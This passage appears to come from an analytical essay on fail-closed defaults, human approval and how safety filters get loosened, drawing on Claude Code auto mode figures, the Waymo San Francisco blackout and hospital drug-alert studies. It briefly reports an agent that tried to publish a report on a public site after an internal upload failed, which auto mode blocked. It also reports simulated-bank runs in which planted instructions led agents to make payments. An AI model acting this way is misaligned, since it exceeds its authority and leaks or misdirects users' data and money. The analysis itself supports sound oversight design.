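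These two figures measure how often people reject a request, not how often they are right to. Most single commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate might be about correct, and a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. The figures do show that the same users don't approve everything by reflex. It is a reasonable guess that they would catch more forbidden actions when reviewing plans, but the study of testers didn't test this because it planted only single commands.

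Asking an open question may also help. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next, which the user couldn't answer by just clicking "yes".

Some actions may be too harmful to send to a reviewer. Auto mode's classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. This fits the table, where even a reviewer who catches 90% of forbidden emails should not see emails with more than a 7% chance of being forbidden.

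A company can estimate c for its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, without carrying it out if they approve. The test would have to use the same wording and the same people as the real escalations, or it would not measure c.

### When every case arrives at once

The calculation also treats each question separately, as if a reviewer were always free to answer it. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco.

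Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals in one day during a large power outage. So many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

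In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a public hearing in March 2026 that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. According to the city, at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told the regulator that San Francisco's records could not show the full effect on emergency response.

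SFCTA also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

The same newspaper reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Waymo hasn't published how many requests they received. If, for example, all 70 were working and each check took one minute, they could answer 70 requests a minute. If 100 arrived every minute, 300 would be waiting after ten minutes, and a car that sent a request at that point would wait more than four minutes. The delay would keep growing for as long as requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

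Cars usually need help independently of one another, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once. Similarly, if the office assistant escalates every unlabelled file and the label store loses its data, every outgoing document will need a human decision at the same time.

The second default then determined what the cars did. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure. Stopping for twenty seconds is cautious for one car at a quiet junction, but it was a poor choice for many cars in streets that ambulances and fire engines needed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular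 cars first. Answering requests one car at a time doesn't allow for that order.

Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the national road safety regulator, drew a similar lesson in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). She wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. That would shorten the queue, but companies would have to pay for staff who have little to do on an ordinary day.

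Waymo has chosen to reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a Waymo product manager said at the hearing that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars that meet an unlit signal then don't need to contact remote staff. A person makes one decision instead of hundreds of identical ones, much as a single ruling on half-public drafts would settle all later cases.

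The drawback is that cars will cross more junctions where the traffic lights are out without a human check, and Waymo hasn't said how often those checks prevented a mistake. The remedy also works only if someone at the company recognises the outage and the message reaches the cars. Koopman wants regulators to require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. If an earthquake also brought down the mobile network, the cars couldn't receive the message or an answer from remote staff, and each would have to use the default its designers had chosen for when no answer arrives.

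## Why strict defaults get loosened

Designers choose a default before anyone uses the filter, but users can press for changes afterwards, and they notice wrongly blocked actions much more than the harm that correct blocks prevent. An employee whose price list misses a buyer's deadline because the filter wrongly held the email knows what went wrong and whom to complain to. When the filter correctly stops a leak, nobody sees the harm it prevented, and the sender may think that block was a mistake too.

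Saltzer and Schroeder saw complaints about wrongly blocked actions as an advantage of denying by default, because they prompt someone to fix the mistake. But a manager who gets thirty complaints a month and no reports of prevented leaks sees only reasons to relax the rule. False alarms led Uber to hold back hard braking, and blocked sign-in pages helped persuade browser makers to accept certificates they could not check.

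Yu and colleagues relaxed one of their own rules because it blocked legitimate work. Their first policy for a simulated bank required the customer to confirm each change in a separate message, but each test task contains only one instruction, so the customer could never confirm. They replaced this with a requirement that the customer's own messages ask for the change. They looked only at runs without attacks when they revised the rule.

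The new rule treats any payment to someone in the customer's transaction history as requested. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, planted instructions led the agent to make such a payment. A second agent model did so in 11 of 140 runs, sending $41,250 of simulated money. The original rule would presumably have stopped these payments, but it would also have stopped ones customers wanted, so the change may still have been right. The researchers could see what the strict rule blocked in the harmless runs, but they couldn't measure the harm it prevented because those runs included no attacks.

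### How many false blocks for each correct one?

Forbidden actions are usually rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are forbidden. This rate is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published one for auto mode. If we apply the error rates it measured for auto mode's first classifier (8.5% false blocks, 6.6% misses) and for both stages together (0.4% and 17%), we get:

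| | First classifier alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, out of 9,990 permitted actions | 849 | 40 |
| Correct blocks, out of 10 forbidden actions | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False blocks for each correct one | 91 | 5 |

The ratios depend on the assumed share of forbidden actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were forbidden, the ratios would fall to about 9 and 0.5. If only one were forbidden, they would rise to about 910 and 48. With 10 forbidden actions, the two-stage filter's false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, a fifth of its current rate, for half of its blocks to be correct.

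A fail-closed filter blocks every action it cannot classify. If 1 in 50 unlabelled files is confidential, it makes 49 false blocks for each correct one. Blocking is still the better default with the earlier losses of 1,000 for a leak and 10 for a false block, because allowing an unlabelled file adds an expected loss of 20 and blocking it adds 9.8. But if an employee runs into ten of these blocks, there is about an 82% chance that all ten are false. People can therefore conclude from experience that a default is useless even when it halves the expected loss.

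### How Claude Code's users responded to prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these prompts, and many found ways to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. The company reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If these are percentages of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one.

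The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

If 1 in 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, so the 97% figure alone does not show that users were careless. The study in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is better evidence that people stop reading. The other figures do not show why users turned the checks off or how much harm followed. Some users may have been running the agent in an isolated environment, where a bad command can do little damage.

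*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also suggests that repeated approval of prompts may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any filter that learns from past approvals, because it would treat approval given out of fatigue as a preference.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and uninformative prompts played a part in 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes trouble, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

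### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have a similar problem with prescribing software, which shows an alert when a physician orders two drugs that interact badly. The physician can usually override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. All five studies that examined harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

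*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why physicians override alerts. It covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions over two years at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Physicians overrode 88.2% of them, even though they had to type a reason and a password each time. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of those.

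Half of the alerts concerned two anti-clotting drugs. The software raised an alert if a physician prescribed both within seven days of each other, as a proxy for the patient taking them together. But most of these patients were switching from one drug to the other. When pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this kind, they found only 88 patients, or 1.1%, for whom both prescriptions were active.

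Another third of the alerts concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. The software did not use the patient's heart measurements, so it raised an alert whether or not they showed a problem. Both problems came from missing or badly measured facts, and neither a stricter nor a looser default would have supplied them.

Physicians also overrode the more useful alerts at about the same rate:

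| Drug pair | Alerts overridden | Reviewed overrides where the pharmacist recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa inhibitor (an anticlotting drug) and another anticlotting drug | 92.4% | 80 of 7,216 (1.1%) |
| Statin and certain antibiotics (macrolides) | 86.6% | 60 of 477 (12.6%) |
| A drug and another that speeds up its breakdown | 92.4% | 19 of 107 (17.8%) |

We would expect this pattern if overriding had become a habit, which *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes as a result of too many false alerts. The pattern doesn't prove that it had, because the physicians may have had good reasons that the pharmacists weighed differently.

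Smaller studies also find that few alerts warrant action. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and that the physician had not acted in those cases.

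Alerts can be useful even when their override rate is high. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Also, a physician who sees a hospital alert usually knows the patient, while an employee whose email is blocked by a filter may not know whether a file is confidential.

### The forms loosening takes

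People can loosen a fail-closed email filter in several ways:

| Form | Example | What can now go out |
|---|---|---|
| Moved threshold | Block at a 10% chance of confidentiality instead of 1% | Files with a chance between 1% and 10% |
| Broad exception | Allow any email to a registered customer | Confidential files addressed to customers |
| "Unknown" recoded as "permitted" | Treat unlabelled files as "Public" | Every unlabelled file |
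| Approval on timeout | Treat an hour's silence as a "yes" | Anything sent when the owner is away |
| Bypass switch | Let employees turn the filter off | Everything |

Moving the threshold limits the damage most, because it affects only files with scores in a known range. But it can still add more expected loss than it avoids. For example, sending a file with a 5% chance of being confidential adds an expected loss of 50 and avoids one of 9.5.

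Recoding "unknown" is harder to notice because the filter's log no longer contains any undecided emails. A bypass switch loosens the filter the most because it also removes blocks based on a clear classification, so a file labelled "Confidential" can leave as easily as an unlabelled one.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that commercial agents reduce prompts either by widening what the agent may do without asking or by relying on a sandbox, an isolated environment that someone must configure correctly. An employee who clicks "always allow" to get past one prompt may therefore create a broad exception that lasts for months.

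*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that downgraded some kinds of alert to reminders. Reminders stopped only 517 of 52,146 problem prescriptions (0.99%), so downgrading an alert had nearly the same effect as removing it.

The other example is infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. Staff can run a pump with or without its drug library, which holds dose limits. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found that sites with more alerts tended to use the library less. The correlation was weak (−0.24) and does not show that alerts caused staff to bypass the library.

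### When loosening is right

The same 10,000 actions show why a company might be right to loosen a filter. With no filter, the 10 forbidden actions would cause a loss of 10,000. The first classifier alone would reduce the total loss only to about 9,150, because its 849 false blocks would cause almost as much loss as the classifier prevented. Using both stages would reduce the total to about 2,100, even though together they miss more forbidden actions than the first classifier alone.

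A strict filter can also prevent less harm than a looser one if people switch it off. The first classifier alone, which is the stricter filter, would stop 9.3 of the 10 forbidden actions, while both stages together would stop 8.3. Suppose nobody bypasses the looser filter, and forbidden actions are equally common whether or not people bypass the stricter one. The stricter filter then stops fewer forbidden actions than the looser one if people bypass it for more than about 11% of actions. If they bypassed it for 25%, the share of Claude Code sessions that began with checks off, it would stop 7.

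A hospital trial shows that a well-chosen block can still do too much. Penn Medicine describes a test, involving nearly 2,000 clinicians, of a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing the anti-clotting drug warfarin with an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in patients taking it. Clinicians could override the block only through a deliberately inconvenient procedure. They dropped the order after 57.2% of these blocks, compared with 13.5% of alerts under the hospitals' usual system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

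The university's review board ended the trial after six months because there were delays in giving four patients a drug they needed, though none came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave some patients without it. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call about such orders, and some 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

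Loosening a rule is easiest to justify when someone has examined what it was blocking. Physicians overrode the alert for drugs against blood clots and the alert for drugs that speed up another drug's breakdown equally often. The Leuven figures support narrowing the first alert, preferably by checking whether the prescriptions overlap, but not relaxing the second.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that surveyed physicians about 35 types of alerts and removed two that its safety staff judged to carry little risk. One of the two only informed physicians that a drug was powerful, without suggesting any action.

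### Limiting exceptions

When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code suspends the user's broadest permission rules, such as those that allow every shell command or any Python program, because the commands they allow would otherwise never reach the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. The suspension undoes earlier loosening without requiring users to rewrite their rules, and the broad rules return when they leave auto mode. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete, and it has not reported how much harm the suspension prevents on its own.

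Exceptions can also have limits from the start. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes a permission system for add-ons to AI agents that prompts the user to allow an action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Approval for the session keeps the limits of the original rule, so if the rule covers one folder, the approval does not extend to the rest of the disk. The published tests did not use these prompts, so they provide no evidence about whether users would accept the limits.

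Hospitals use expiry dates too. *“Antibiotic hardstop” on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) describes Australian hospitals where antibiotic orders expire after five days by default, to encourage physicians to review them. An expiry date is itself a fail-closed default. If nobody renews a permission that people still need, the filter starts wrongly blocking actions again. If renewal takes only one click, people may renew permissions without thinking.

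### Denials that users cannot override

Auto mode bans sending secrets outside, and an organisation can add its own hard denials. Users can avoid these denials by leaving auto mode, unless the organisation prevents them from switching.

Some users make their own settings stricter. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article about customers on the vendor's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, deny commands that delete whole folders. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These users chose the categories themselves and could see the reason for each one. However, a vendor is unlikely to publish accounts from customers who found its product too strict.

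Hospital data suggest that firm denials work when they are rare. In the hospital that downgraded some alerts to reminders, mandatory alerts made up only about 3% of the total and stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they applied to, compared with 54.2% for ordinary warnings. These figures don't measure whether the prescriptions should have been stopped.

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on alerts that users cannot dismiss by themselves. According to the review, as quoted by the trade publication TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of such alerts to their low frequency.

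The review's definition of a hard stop includes alerts that a third party can override. This kind of hard stop suits undecided cases better than an absolute denial. A company may want nobody to be able to send a file that the filter has classified as confidential, but when the filter cannot classify a file, an absolute denial makes every false block permanent. If only the file's owner can override the block, the employee can ask the owner for an exception but cannot waive the rule alone.

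### Replaying old sessions and reviewing samples

The replay test that revealed the fault in the telephone company's rule can also show how much work a rule would affect. Yu and colleagues had recorded 96 sessions in which an unfiltered agent succeeded, and 49 of them included a legitimate payment request. The rule would have refused 47 of those 49 requests, so it would have disrupted about half of the sessions.

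The rule also applied its overdue-bill condition to the tool that reconnects a customer's line, where it blocked none of 44 calls in successful sessions. The designer could therefore keep the rule on the reconnection tool and remove it from the other, a much narrower change than deleting it. Hospitals look for similar faults in their alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert intended for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record.

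Replay can find only some mistakes. It flagged none of the rules for the airline or the shop, although one airline rule would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful sessions. A successful session can also include a call that the policy forbids, so a high refusal rate is a reason to investigate a rule but doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. Replay looks only for excessive refusals, so it can show where to loosen a rule but not where to tighten one.

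Reviewing individual cases takes more work but gives a clearer answer. Yu and colleagues had a second language model review 109 refusals from the replays of the airline's and shop's rules, and it labeled 57 of the refused calls permissible. Of these, 48 depended on whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes, which someone with authority over the policy has to decide. Another 6 were the model's mistakes, according to the records, and only 3 were clear false blocks. If the researchers had relaxed the rules every time the model labeled a refused call permissible, most of the rule changes would have settled the question about customer consent without anyone deciding it.

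In their regular reviews, the Leuven pharmacists recommended action on 453 overridden alerts, and physicians accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. The hospital could let physicians override an alert because a pharmacist might still catch a mistake before it did much harm. But a company cannot retrieve a leaked price list, so it should review blocked files before it relaxes the rule.

Suppose the company needs to know whether 1 in 50 of its unlabelled files is confidential, which would justify failing closed, or only 1 in 200, which would not. A random sample of 500 blocked files would contain about 10 confidential ones in the first case and 2 or 3 in the second, which is usually enough to tell the two cases apart. At a loss of 2 per review, the total loss would be 1,000, the same as from one leak. The reviews would also give the manager a list of leaks the filter had prevented, to weigh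 against the month's thirty complaints.
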